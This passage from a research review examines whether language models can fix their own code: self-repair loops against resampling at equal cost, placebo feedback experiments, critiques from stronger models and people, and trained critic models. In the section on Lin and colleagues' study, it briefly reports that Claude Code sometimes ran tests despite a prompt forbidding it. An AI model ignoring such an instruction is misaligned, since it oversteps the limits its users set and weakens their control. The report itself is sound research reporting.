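The models Jin and Chen tested accepted faulty code at low rates, but the bugs were planted, such as a wrong operator or a missing step. Those rates may understate how often a model accepts its own faulty code, particularly when it misread the task and repeats the misreading in its review.

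### Letting the model revise

Misjudging a correct program does harm only when the model then rewrites it. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured judging and rewriting together with CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares correction methods across several models. On HumanEval, the average first-attempt score was 72.7 per cent. RCI, in which the model criticises its answer and then revises it, lowered the score to 67.5. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes specific questions about its answer and works through them, raised it to 77.0.

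The better result for specific questions fits the survey's exception for answers that break into checkable parts, but the evidence is weak. CorrectBench uses about 100 problems from each source, so each difference amounts to four or five problems, averaged over models. A plain instruction to reason step by step, with no correction, cut the score to 60.1. Such a large drop suggests that the prompt format strongly affected the scores, which makes the smaller differences between correction methods hard to interpret. The benchmark has no HumanEval scores for Self-Refine or Reflexion.

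Another kind of loop replaces the critique with a numerical estimate of the model's uncertainty. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, an ICML workshop paper, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to estimate from a model's internal activations how uncertain the model was about a program. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the system regenerated the program with more randomness, up to five times, until the estimate fell.

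Rakasi and colleagues used a classifier's estimate of whether code was correct to trigger rewrites in three small models, with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. On 31 HumanEval problems, this lowered every model's score, two of them by only one problem. On 155 harder problems from BigCodeBench, two models solved five and six fewer problems, and the weakest solved nine more. Rakasi and colleagues say the losses occurred because wrong random answers replaced correct first answers. The classifier's estimate was only weakly related to whether the code was correct, so it often triggered unnecessary rewrites.

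A second version of the loop regenerated programs until they passed the benchmark's own tests. This raised every score by 6 to 26 points, but it could not have lowered any of them, because the same tests determined the scores.

### When repairs outweigh damage

A short calculation shows when an intrinsic loop helps. Suppose the model reviews every program once and rewrites only those it flags as wrong. Let

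- *a* be the share of programs that are correct at first,
- *d* the share of wrong programs that the model flags,
- *r* the share of those flagged wrong programs that it fixes,
- *f* the share of correct programs that it flags, which are false alarms,
- *b* the share of those flagged correct programs that it breaks.

Wrong programs make up 1 − *a* of the total, so repairs add (1 − *a*)*dr* to the share that is correct. Damage to good programs subtracts *afb*. The change in accuracy is

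(1 − *a*)*dr* − *afb*.

If *d* = 0.5, *r* = 0.3, *f* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4, the model repairs 15 per cent of wrong programs and breaks 4 per cent of correct ones. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. The table shows the effect in percentage points at three levels of initial accuracy.

| Correct at first (*a*) | Added by repairs | Lost to damage | Net change | Net change with no false alarms |
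|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.5 | 2.0 | +5.5 | +7.5 |
| 0.80 | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 | +3.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 3.8 | −3.05 | +0.75 |

With the same reviewing skill, the loop helps a model that writes many wrong programs but harms one that writes few, because the stronger model has fewer errors to fix and more correct programs to break. The loop helps only while initial accuracy *a* is below *dr*/(*dr* + *fb*), where *dr* is the rate at which the model repairs wrong programs and *fb* is the rate at which it breaks correct ones. That threshold is about 0.79 here. At 95 per cent initial accuracy, *dr* would have to be more than 19 times *fb*.

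A test that never rejects a correct program sets *f* to zero and removes the second term, so the loop can no longer lower accuracy, even if the programmer is already good or the repairs are poor. This holds even if the tests miss some wrong programs. A suite that misses half of them leaves *d* at 0.5, and at *a* = 0.8 the loop gains 3 points instead of losing 0.2. If the suite catches every wrong program, *d* is 1 and the gain is 6 points. A failed test may also raise *r*, since its output can help to locate the fault.

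Jin and Chen's results give a rough idea of the real values of *d* and *f*. Suppose a model writes correct code 90 per cent of the time and reviews it with the same error rates as GPT-4o on HumanEval programs. When prompted for a verdict, explanation and fix, it flags every wrong program and 73.2 per cent of correct ones. Even if it fixed all the wrong programs, the loop would raise accuracy only if the model broke fewer than about 15 per cent of the correct programs it rewrote. With the simplest prompt, the limit is about 41 per cent because the model raises far fewer false alarms. Repairs are never perfect, so the real limits are lower.

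The formula treats flagging and fixing as separate steps, but models don't always separate them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured the two separately on mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, yet it fixed 43 when asked to check its work and correct any errors. It apparently solved some problems afresh without first noticing a mistake. Counting how many wrong answers become right and how many right ones become wrong is therefore safer than multiplying rates from separate prompts. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a study of code repair, tracks changes in both directions.

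### Whether "cannot self-correct" still holds

Much of the negative evidence comes from models that few people would choose today. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and most of the models in *The Counterfeit Conundrum* date from 2023. Rakasi and colleagues' paper is recent, but its models are tiny. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the effect Huang and colleagues found may be larger or smaller in newer models.

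Some newer models do correct themselves without outside help, at least on certain tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five of them to revisit their answers with no tools or answer key. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Solutions to these problems are easier to check than to find. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97 to 100, and neither model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

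On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed about 20 per cent of its wrong answers but spoiled about 38 per cent of its right ones, and its score fell from 35.0 to 34.5. Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed 25 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled only 3.5 per cent of its right ones. Because 84 per cent of its answers were already right, its score rose by only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Across the BBEH tasks, the models gained more where answers were easier to verify.

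These results refute the general claim that models cannot self-correct. They are weaker evidence about code, which Stav and colleagues did not test. A model can follow a short program on a chosen input much as it checks a logical formula. But it also has to choose an input that exposes the fault and work out what the description requires, which Jin and Chen's models often got wrong.

Reasoning models also complicate the test because they can check and revise their work before giving a first answer, so a later request to review it repeats that work. Stav and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for Gemini's small gains, and Tie and colleagues also found that additional correction methods did little for reasoning models. Li proposes that the errors left in a strong model's answers are harder to fix. In Li's experiment, the strongest model, DeepSeek-Chat, fixed 17 per cent of its wrong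 solutions, against 27 per cent for GPT-3.5, but it had made only 30 errors, too few to establish a difference.

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to the idea that code generation needs feedback from execution. It tested two coding agents, systems that let a model read, edit and run the files of a software project: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The test used 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. In one condition, the agents could run tests freely. In another, the prompt forbade it and the software that the projects depend on was missing. Over 400 attempts in each condition, the agents fixed 279 bugs with execution and 274 without, a difference of 1.25 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

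Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite being told not to, and got a usable result about 0.4 times per task. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated half of its tasks with the test commands blocked. Claude Code fixed 63 of 100 bugs, compared with 67 when it could run tests freely. A real loss of several points could easily go unnoticed in samples of this size. The results met a formal standard for equivalence to within 5 points in only one of the six pairings of agent and benchmark.

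The models may also have seen some of the fixes in training, since SWE-bench draws on public projects. Lin and colleagues address this with a third agent, built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified, the source of half the tasks. It did equally well with and without execution. This is only partly reassuring, because SWE-bench Verified is a selection from an older benchmark, so the fixes were public before its release. The agent also solved only about one task in ten either way, which would make a difference hard to detect.

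Even taken at face value, the result concerns the whole task of fixing a bug, not the correction of a failed attempt. Without execution, Claude Code made a single edit 66 per cent of the time and Codex 58 per cent, so there was usually no later revision to measure. When the agents could run code, the feedback was often poor. In most of the tasks they failed under both conditions, the tests they chose had passed at least once. Lin and colleagues show that capable agents can often fix a bug by reading the code, and that the tests they choose to run add little. A separate experiment would be needed to test whether the same models can find the mistakes in their own failed patches without help. It would give them those patches along with correct ones, without saying which were which.

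## Comparisons with resampling at equal cost

A self-repair loop can fix many failed programs and still waste tokens, the fragments of text that providers use to measure a model's work, if resampling would have solved more problems with the same token budget. Comparisons at equal cost therefore give both methods the same budget and the same tests for recognising a correct program.

### What a repair has to beat

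Suppose a fresh program costs 400 tokens and is correct 10 per cent of the time. A repair costs 700 tokens, because the model has to read the failed program and write a critique, and it succeeds 15 per cent of the time. Per attempt, repair looks clearly better. But 2,800 tokens buy either seven fresh programs or four repairs, and if the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

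- 1 − 0.90⁷ ≈ 52 per cent for resampling,
- 1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 48 per cent for repair.

Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, give the general rule. If a method succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c* per try, a budget *C* buys *C*/*c* tries, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^(*C*/*c*). The best method is the one with the highest value of

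−ln(1 − *p*) / *c*.

In the example, this comes to 0.263 per thousand tokens for resampling and 0.232 for repair. To match resampling, a 700-token repair would have to succeed about 16.8 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^(700/400)).

Four repairs of one failed program may all inherit the same mistake, so the 48 per cent is probably too high. The figure for resampling may also be too high, because 10 per cent is an average over problems. If the model always solved one problem in ten and never solved the others, seven samples would still solve only 10 per cent. A repair that solved any of the other problems would then be worth far more than the formula suggests. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

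Both methods use the tests to pick out a correct program, and a repair loop also uses them to give the model error messages. If the two methods tie, showing the model its errors helped no more than another try, though the tests may still have helped by identifying a correct program.

### Repair trees

Olausson and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of this kind. They evaluated repair trees, each of which starts from the task description, branches into several initial programs, and branches again into one or more repairs of each failed program. They compared a tree with *n* initial programs and *m* repairs of each with pass@k for *k* = *n* + *nm* fresh samples.

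"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" tested Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 tasks from APPS, whose coding problems range from introductory exercises to competition questions. Because sampling thousands of separate repair trees would have taken too much computation, it grew one large tree for each task from 50 initial programs, then randomly drew 1,000 smaller trees from it for each configuration.

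For GPT-4 on APPS, ten initial programs with one repair each had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh samples. Two initial programs with ten repairs each had only 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh samples. These are ratios, not percentage points, so if resampling solved 60 per cent of tasks, a ratio of 1.05 would mean solving 63 per cent. The best configuration for GPT-4 beat resampling by 8 per cent. On HumanEval, the largest gains were 10 per cent for Code Llama and 3 per cent for GPT-3.5, which already solved nearly every task. On APPS, GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only with many initial programs, while Code Llama mostly matched resampling or fell behind it.

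All the models did better, relative to resampling, when more of the budget went to initial programs. Adding repairs to each program helped little at large budgets and often lowered the pass rate at small ones. Olausson and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the starting points. A repair usually works only if the failed program is already close to a correct one. If there are only two initial programs and both use the wrong algorithm, all twenty repairs start from a wrong algorithm. Starting with ten programs makes it more likely that at least one is nearly right. The best-performing configuration is also the one most like resampling, since half of its programs are fresh samples.

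It was hard to predict when repair would beat resampling, because the conditions that help repair also help resampling. GPT-4's repairs passed 28.8 per cent of the time on introductory APPS tasks and 8.7 per cent on interview-level ones, but a fresh program is also more likely to be correct on an introductory task. As tasks got harder, repair gained more over resampling for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and less for Code Llama. GPT-3.5 gained up to 34 per cent on competition problems. Olausson and colleagues suspect that weak critiques limit repair, and better critiques from stronger models or from people raised its success rate.

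Counting only programs favors repair because it leaves out the tokens used for critiques. In an appendix, Olausson and colleagues therefore introduce pass@t, the expected pass rate of a repair tree plotted against the expected number of program and critique tokens in it. In the batched version, the model writes all the initial programs at once, then all the repairs. In the sequential version, it writes one program, tries to repair it, and starts a new one only after using up its repair attempts, much as a person does with a chat assistant. The main trends held in both versions, but repair did somewhat worse in the sequential one, especially where the model's initial programs already passed often.

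### Placebo experiments on small models

A feedback message usually combines the failed code, the test results and an instruction to try again, and any of these could help or harm. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated them with a placebo, a message that looks like feedback but contains no information about the bug. The study tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP with extended tests. It included 290 task-model pairs in which all eight earlier programs had failed the basic tests. The models wrote four new programs for each pair under each condition, and the pair counted as solved if at least one passed both the basic tests and a hidden set.

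| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, of 290 | Average prompt length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 | 406 |
| Failed code and up to six failed test cases | 26 | 1,483 |
| Failed test cases only | 15 | 655 |
| Failed code and generic bullet points (placebo) | 11 | 1,476 |
| Failed code only | 8 | 1,290 |

Showing a model its failed code and asking for a correction worked worse than resampling without showing it the code. Resampling solved 25 pairs that the code-only prompt did not, against 7 the other way round (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple comparisons). Adding the failed test cases to the prompt improved the results, but only to the level of resampling. This prompt also beat a placebo with the same code, instruction and number of bullet points by 22 pairs to 7, so the content of the test results mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

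As İşcan points out, the tie does not prove that the two methods are equally good, because there could still be a real difference with 26 successes each. İşcan also equalised only the number of programs written, not the computation used to read the prompts. The prompts with code and test cases were more than three times as long, so resampling reached 26 successes with less computation.

Most of the loop's successes came early, with 17 in the first two rounds compared with 8 for resampling. This lead is partly luck, because every round of resampling uses the same prompt, so its slow start (4, 4, 7 and 11 new successes in the four rounds) can only be luck. The lead is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that repair has an advantage on a very small budget.

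The study has larger limits, including its single author and very small models. Restricting the sample to tasks that had already failed eight times suits a study of hard cases, but it excludes tasks that either method would have solved easily. İşcan fixed the hypotheses in advance, though in the project's own version history rather than a public registry, and tested them with newly generated programs on the same tasks that had suggested them. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, the comparison between test results and placebo came out in the opposite direction.

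Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a similar experiment a month later on all 378 tasks of the extended MBPP. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models made one attempt and then up to eight retries. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model size | No retry | Resampling | Failed code and a bare failure notice | Failed code and test output | The same, with a written diagnosis first |
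|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

With feedback from tests, the smallest model scored 12.2 points higher than with a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than with resampling for the same number of tries. With the written diagnosis, which resembles the reflection step in Reflexion, the 7B model scored 0.8 points higher than with resampling. That difference was not statistically significant, and the diagnosis used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

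Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to edit it instead of trying another approach. When the model could see its previous attempt, between 33 and 68 per cent of retries were nearly identical to it, depending on the model and condition, compared with 2 to 14 per cent under resampling. Because of this, the independence assumption in the worked example favours repair. The longer prompt could also explain the loss, and İşcan's design could not rule this out. But when Verma added two solved programs for other tasks to the prompt, the scores did not change significantly.

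In both studies, showing small models only their failed code worked less well than resampling. Test results helped clearly in İşcan's experiment but made no significant difference in Verma's. Model size cannot explain this difference, because both studies include a 1.5B version of the same model. İşcan kept only the hardest tasks and always showed the best failed program so far, and either choice may have made the test cases more useful. The result reversed in İşcan's smaller sample, so it remains unclear how much test output helps models of this size.

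Anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is better. Verma added two DeepSeek-Coder models and a full-precision run of the smallest Qwen model. Across the six set-ups, seeing the failed code lowered the success rate by 13.8 points for the weakest model and 1.9 for the strongest. If the trend continues, the harm should disappear in models not much stronger than the 7B one. Even then, repair would be worthwhile only if the feedback raised the success rate enough to justify the extra compute.

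### Larger and newer models

Arimbur reports the best result for repair. As well as running before-and-after tests, it compared a loop of up to five attempts against five fresh samples on HumanEval, using four open models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Solved by repair (%) | Tokens | Solved by resampling (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 195,000 | 79.9 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 112,000 | 90.9 | 231,000 |
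| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 155,000 | 86.0 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 102,000 | 92.7 | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that error messages become more valuable than fresh samples as models improve. The pass rates are consistent with this, but the differences are small. For Llama 3.3 70B, the two methods differ by four problems, about as much as the model's first-attempt score varied between identical runs. The loop also used the model's most predictable setting while resampling used a temperature of 0.8, so the comparison mixes the effects of feedback and randomness.

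The token counts are even weaker evidence. The loop stopped as soon as a program passed, whereas resampling drew five samples for every problem. For Llama 3.3 70B, resampling used 231,000 tokens over 820 samples, or about 282 per sample. If it had also stopped at the first success, and its first sample had been correct as often as the loop's first attempt (82.9 per cent of the time), it would have needed at most about 78,000 tokens, compared with the loop's 112,000. In Verma's experiment, where both methods stopped on success, resampling generated the fewest tokens at every model size.

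Dong and Shigida come closest to an equal-cost test on frontier models, though the models date from 2025. They tested models including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, all published after the models' release. One method repeatedly requested complete solutions in separate calls. The other used SWE-agent, a framework in which the model writes, runs and debugs code in a terminal, and can submit a solution to the site and see the verdict. Each method had a budget of two dollars per problem, and a second comparison capped the number of calls at 50.

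Independent samples solved more problems than the agent at every budget, for each model and each difficulty level, whether the budget was in dollars or in calls. Three shorter agent runs for the same money still solved fewer problems. Part of the reason is that an agent's context grows as it works. On one easy problem, single calls to Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded just under 30 per cent of the time, while the cost of an agent run rose almost with the square of the number of calls. Because cost rises this way, an agent run has a best length, after which starting again is a better use of the money. The agents also got stuck, and in some failed runs they cycled through small variations on one wrong idea.

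This test evaluates one agent framework, not repair alone. A plain loop that sends back a failed program and its error would have much less overhead. Dong and Shigida also limit their conclusion to self-contained problems. In a large software project, a fresh attempt has to find and read the relevant files again, so starting over takes more computation than it does in a contest.

The most recent evidence includes a current frontier model but mostly concerns qualities other than correctness. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making generated code more readable, efficient or secure, and found that few gave the technique and its baseline equal computation. Kadam then compared ten techniques on Claude Opus 5.5 and three open models, with budgets of 4, 8 and 16 calls. The baseline was best-of-n, which generates several programs and keeps the one that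 a ranking rule scores highest. Kadam's ranking rule relied heavily on static analysers.

Best-of-n matched or beat self-refinement and a separate reviewer agent in at least 13 of every 16 comparisons on measures that the ranking rule did not optimise, such as code complexity and resistance to attack. A loop that fed analyser warnings back to the model did better than best-of-n only on the number of warnings, and a language model acting as judge rated the loop's code lower for all four models. On the two models with the highest first-attempt scores, nearly every technique reduced correctness on the extended HumanEval, and the analyser loop lowered it by up to 9.94 points. On contest problems published after the models' training, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

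Kadam also compared 66 published techniques of many kinds with best-of-n on one open model, Gemma 4 31B. Fifty-one beat a single attempt on their main goal, but 22 did worse than best-of-n and only one beat it by more than the margin of error. Chance alone would produce about two such wins.

Kadam's budgets limit calls, not tokens, and the loops often stopped early, using about 60 per cent of their budget on average. Best-of-n therefore used more computation, which could account for some of its lead. The study has a single author, whose employer funded it. Claude Opus 5.5 was both a tested model and a judge, although its judgments largely matched those of a second judge from another company.

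The old result has thus held up for 2025 frontier models on contest problems, with an agent in place of a simple loop, and for Claude Opus 5.5 on code quality. None of these studies repeats the original experiment on a 2026 frontier model, with failed tests as the feedback, correctness as the goal and equal tokens for both methods, so the original result is untested for those models. It is even less certain for work in large repositories, where fresh attempts take a lot of compute.

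## Experiments that change who writes the feedback

A repair can fail because the critique was wrong or because the model could not act on a correct one. To separate these causes, experimenters keep the failing program and the repairing model the same and replace only the critique. If more repairs then succeed, the original critiques caused some of the failures.

### Critiques from a stronger model

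Olausson and colleagues first had a stronger model write the critiques while a weaker one wrote the programs and the repairs. For APPS, they prompted the stronger model to write two or three sentences and no code, so that it could not just give the weaker model a solution. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed all the tests.

| Programs and repairs | Critiques | HumanEval | APPS |
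|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | Code Llama | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Code Llama | GPT-3.5 | 20.1 | 2.2 |
| Code Llama | GPT-4 | 39.3 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 22.4 | 4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | – | 11.5 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 49.6 | 10.8 |

When a stronger model wrote the critiques, the weaker models also beat resampling at every budget, measured by the number of programs. That measure leaves out the critic's higher price, and anyone with access to GPT-4 could ask it to write the program instead. The result is more useful as evidence that Code Llama and GPT-3.5 could make many repairs that they did not make when working from their own critiques.

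The stronger critic may have supplied solutions as well as diagnoses, because a model that is better at finding faults is usually also better at solving the problem, and even a short critique can name the right algorithm. GPT-4's critiques also did not make up for GPT-3.5's weaker programming on hard problems. On introductory APPS tasks, GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's critiques succeeded in 29.1 per cent of repairs, about the same as GPT-4 repairing its own programs. On competition problems, it succeeded in 3.3 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for GPT-4. The comparison is loose because the two models were repairing different programs.

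### Critiques from people

For the second experiment, Olausson and colleagues chose 20 APPS tasks and took two failing GPT-4 programs for each. Sixteen participants (15 graduate students and one professional machine learning engineer) each explained what was wrong with five programs, so every program received two human critiques. GPT-4 also wrote two critiques of each program, then generated 25 repairs from each human and GPT-4 critique.

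| Difficulty | Tasks | Repairs that passed with GPT-4's critiques (%) | With human critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 14 | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Interview | 3 | 19.3 | 45.7 |
| Competition | 3 | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| All | 20 | 33.3 | 52.6 |

Human critiques multiplied the success rate by about 1.5 on introductory tasks and by 4 on competition problems. The second figure rests on very little evidence, because only 44 repairs of competition programs succeeded with human critiques, and 25 of those came from a single critique.

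The 2,000 repairs in each condition are also far from independent, because the 25 repairs based on the same critique often succeeded or failed together. For three programs, one person's critique led to 25 successes and the other person's to none. Counting programs is therefore safer. Human critiques did better on 20 of the 40, GPT-4's did better on five, and the two tied on 15. GPT-4 repaired seven programs only with human critiques and one only with its own. It failed to repair nine programs with either kind of critique.

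Olausson and colleagues then read all 160 critiques to see how they differed. On a quick read, 32 of GPT-4's 80 were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. In one task, a program had to name the candidate with more votes than any other, but GPT-4's program required more than half of all votes. GPT-4's critique suggested accepting exactly half as well, which would not have fixed the real mistake.

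People expressed uncertainty in 7 of their critiques and GPT-4 in none. People also suggested large changes slightly more often (23 critiques against 18) and small ones less often (42 against 54). Most of this difference in the size of suggested changes disappears when the plainly inaccurate critiques are excluded, with 29 per cent of the remaining human critiques and 27 per cent of GPT-4's proposing a large change. That leaves accuracy as the clearest difference. Copying is unlikely to explain the human advantage, because only two human critiques contained blocks of code or pseudocode.

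The participants had more information than GPT-4, so the experiment does not show that people diagnose better from the same information. They saw two of GPT-4's explanations as well as the error message, and could run the code and search online. GPT-4 had only the task, the program and the error message. The experimenters also took GPT-4's critiques from replies that included a repaired program, which they removed, so some critiques may have been less complete than ones written to stand alone. They did not record how long the participants took. They also did not test GPT-4's repairs without a critique, so the 33.3 per cent could be higher or lower than it would have managed without one.

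### Telling the model only where the mistake is

A critique usually contains several kinds of help. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) isolated one, the location of the mistake. They used reasoning problems rather than code, such as sorting words or tracking objects as people swap them. Google's PaLM 2 solved each problem in numbered steps, and annotators or a matching program marked the first wrong step.

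Models were poor at finding that step themselves. GPT-4, the best of the five tested, correctly identified the step or correctly reported that there was none in 52.9 per cent of cases. Human annotators without special expertise agreed with each other almost perfectly on the four tasks they marked.

To test correction separately, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 only the location of the mistake. They kept the steps before the mistake, had the model write a different version of the wrong step, and let it continue from there. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that became right.

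| Task | Restart at the true mistake | Restart at a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 |

The control matters because restarting anywhere gives the model another chance. Knowing the error's location raised the success rate by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5. But more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, so the title's claim that models "can correct" errors is only partly true. Locating a fault in a program is also harder than marking a wrong step, because a program with the wrong algorithm may have no single faulty line.

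Tyen and colleagues also simulated imperfect locators. On most tasks, the gains began to outweigh the damage to correct answers when the locator was right about 60 to 70 per cent of the time. A small classifier trained on four of the tasks and tested on the fifth usually did better than a prompted PaLM 2, but its best score was 37.7 per cent.

### Training a critic on the repairs it leads to

Human critiques are too expensive to collect for every failed program, but they can serve as training data. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), Angelica Chen, Scheurer and colleagues used human feedback to produce corrected programs and then trained a 6.1-billion-parameter model on them. The model's first-attempt score on MBPP rose by 10 points, more than it did with training on programs that people had repaired. Once trained, the model needed no human feedback.

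Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, removed people altogether and trained the critic instead of the programmer. It is hard to score a critique directly, but easy to check whether it leads to a working program. Their critic, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, learned in two stages:

1. The model wrote critiques with hints about how each program had done on the tests. It then learned to produce similar critiques without the hints.
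2. For each program, the critic wrote several critiques, a fixed copy of the original model revised the program once from each, and the tests scored the revisions. Training made critiques more likely if their revisions did better than the group's average.

If every critique in a group led to success, or every one to failure, the critic learned nothing from the group, so training concentrated on programs where the choice of critique mattered. After training, the critic received only the problem and the program, with no test results. These are the results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. The last two columns are percentages of all programs.

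| What guided the revision | Solved (%) | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.9 | – | – |
| Raw test results | 9.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| The model's own critique | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Its own critique, written after seeing test results | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Critic after stage 1 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Critic after both stages | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| The same critic, up to five rounds | 16.2 | 9.2 | 0.9 |

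The fully trained critic did as well without test results as the untrained model did with them. Its training still relied on tests, since every reward in the second stage came from running code. The outside signal therefore need not be available each time the critic is used, though this doesn't show that models can learn to criticise with no outside signal at all.

Judging programs and helping to repair them were also partly separate skills. The first stage made the critic better at judging whether programs were correct. Its score on a measure that balances missed errors and false alarms rose from 61.2 to 68.6, but its critiques led to no more solved problems than the untrained model's. The second stage raised that score only to 69.1 but increased the number of solved problems by two fifths.

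Xie and colleagues also paired the critic with GPT-4o, which wrote better code than the model they had trained. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's score rose from 20.6 to 25.5 per cent over five rounds with the trained critic, but stayed at 20.6 with its own critiques. They present this as evidence for scalable oversight, because a weaker model's critiques improved a stronger model's code. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, GPT-4o scored lower with the trained critic (34.1 per cent) than with its own critiques (35.2) or the untrained model's (35.5). On the extended MBPP, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's first-attempt score by only 0.3 points. Oversight would also require a critic whose verdicts people can rely on, but this critic was rewarded for successful repairs.

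*SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a more recent critic from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to prove theorems by breaking them into smaller goals. Its critiques follow a fixed format that lists what the program has to do, identifies where the draft falls short, and adds a checklist of unusual inputs. In one task, the program had to count the three-digit even numbers that can be formed from given digits, and the draft counted 022 as a three-digit number. A critique that lists "the first digit cannot be zero" as a separate requirement points to a small repair.

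The critic's reward combined the improvement in test results, the critique's similarity to critiques from a larger model, and GPT-5.2's score for the critique's quality. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote and revised the code.

| Method | LiveCodeBench, solved of 175 | BigCodeBench Hard, solved of 148 |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36 | 51 |
| Self-Refine | 58 | – |
| Reflexion | 64 | 54 |
| SCOPE, critic untrained | 64 | – |
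| SCOPE, critic trained on example critiques | 62 | 62 |
| SCOPE, full training | 69 | 63 |

SCOPE's lead over Reflexion is notable because its critic, unlike Reflexion's, received no failing inputs or error messages, but the cause of the lead is uncertain. The Reflexion and Self-Refine loops used a different critic, Qwen3-8B, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the critique's format from that of the model that wrote it. Before any training, SCOPE's critic tied with Reflexion on LiveCodeBench. Compared with the first training stage, reinforcement learning added seven solved tasks on LiveCodeBench and one on BigCodeBench. Zhang and colleagues regard BigCodeBench as the cleaner test of generalisation because the critic had trained on earlier LiveCodeBench problems.

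### What makes a critique useful

The evidence is strongest for accuracy. FeedbackEval comes close to isolating it, because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote critiques with and without access to the correct solution. For all five repairing models that Dai and colleagues tested, the success rate was 2.9 to 5.1 percentage points lower with the unaided critiques than with a bare message that the code was wrong. With critiques written with access to the solution, it was 11.4 to 16.4 points higher than with the unaided ones. Some of that gain may come from critiques that passed details of the solution to the repairing model.

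When Lalonde and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, unaided critiques again scored below the bare message, by 7.3 points for GPT-4o and 6.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their replication reused the original critiques, so it confirms that those texts mislead models but does not show that a new set would. The early version of FeedbackEval that they replicated labels these critiques "human feedback", although GPT-4o-mini wrote them all.

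Telling the model where the error is also helps, at least on the reasoning tasks Tyen and colleagues tested. The evidence for code is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues marked the faulty lines by hand in BigCodeBench programs that failed without a critic. The main edit was within 20 lines of the fault in 8 of SCOPE's 19 successful repairs and 5 of Reflexion's 16. These counts are too small to establish a difference.

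Two studies found opposite effects on the size of revisions. The trained critic of Xie and colleagues led to larger revisions than self-critique did, with an average similarity between the old and new programs of 0.31, against 0.48. SCOPE's successful repairs were smaller than Reflexion's, changing a median of 28 lines against 35. The difference may come from the tasks. A failed solution to a competition problem often uses the wrong algorithm and needs rewriting, while a program that calls a library incorrectly may need only a few new lines. A good critic would then have to tell these failures apart. Large revisions can also cause more timeouts. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6 per cent of the programs revised with the trained critic ran out of time, compared with 10.5 per cent of first attempts.

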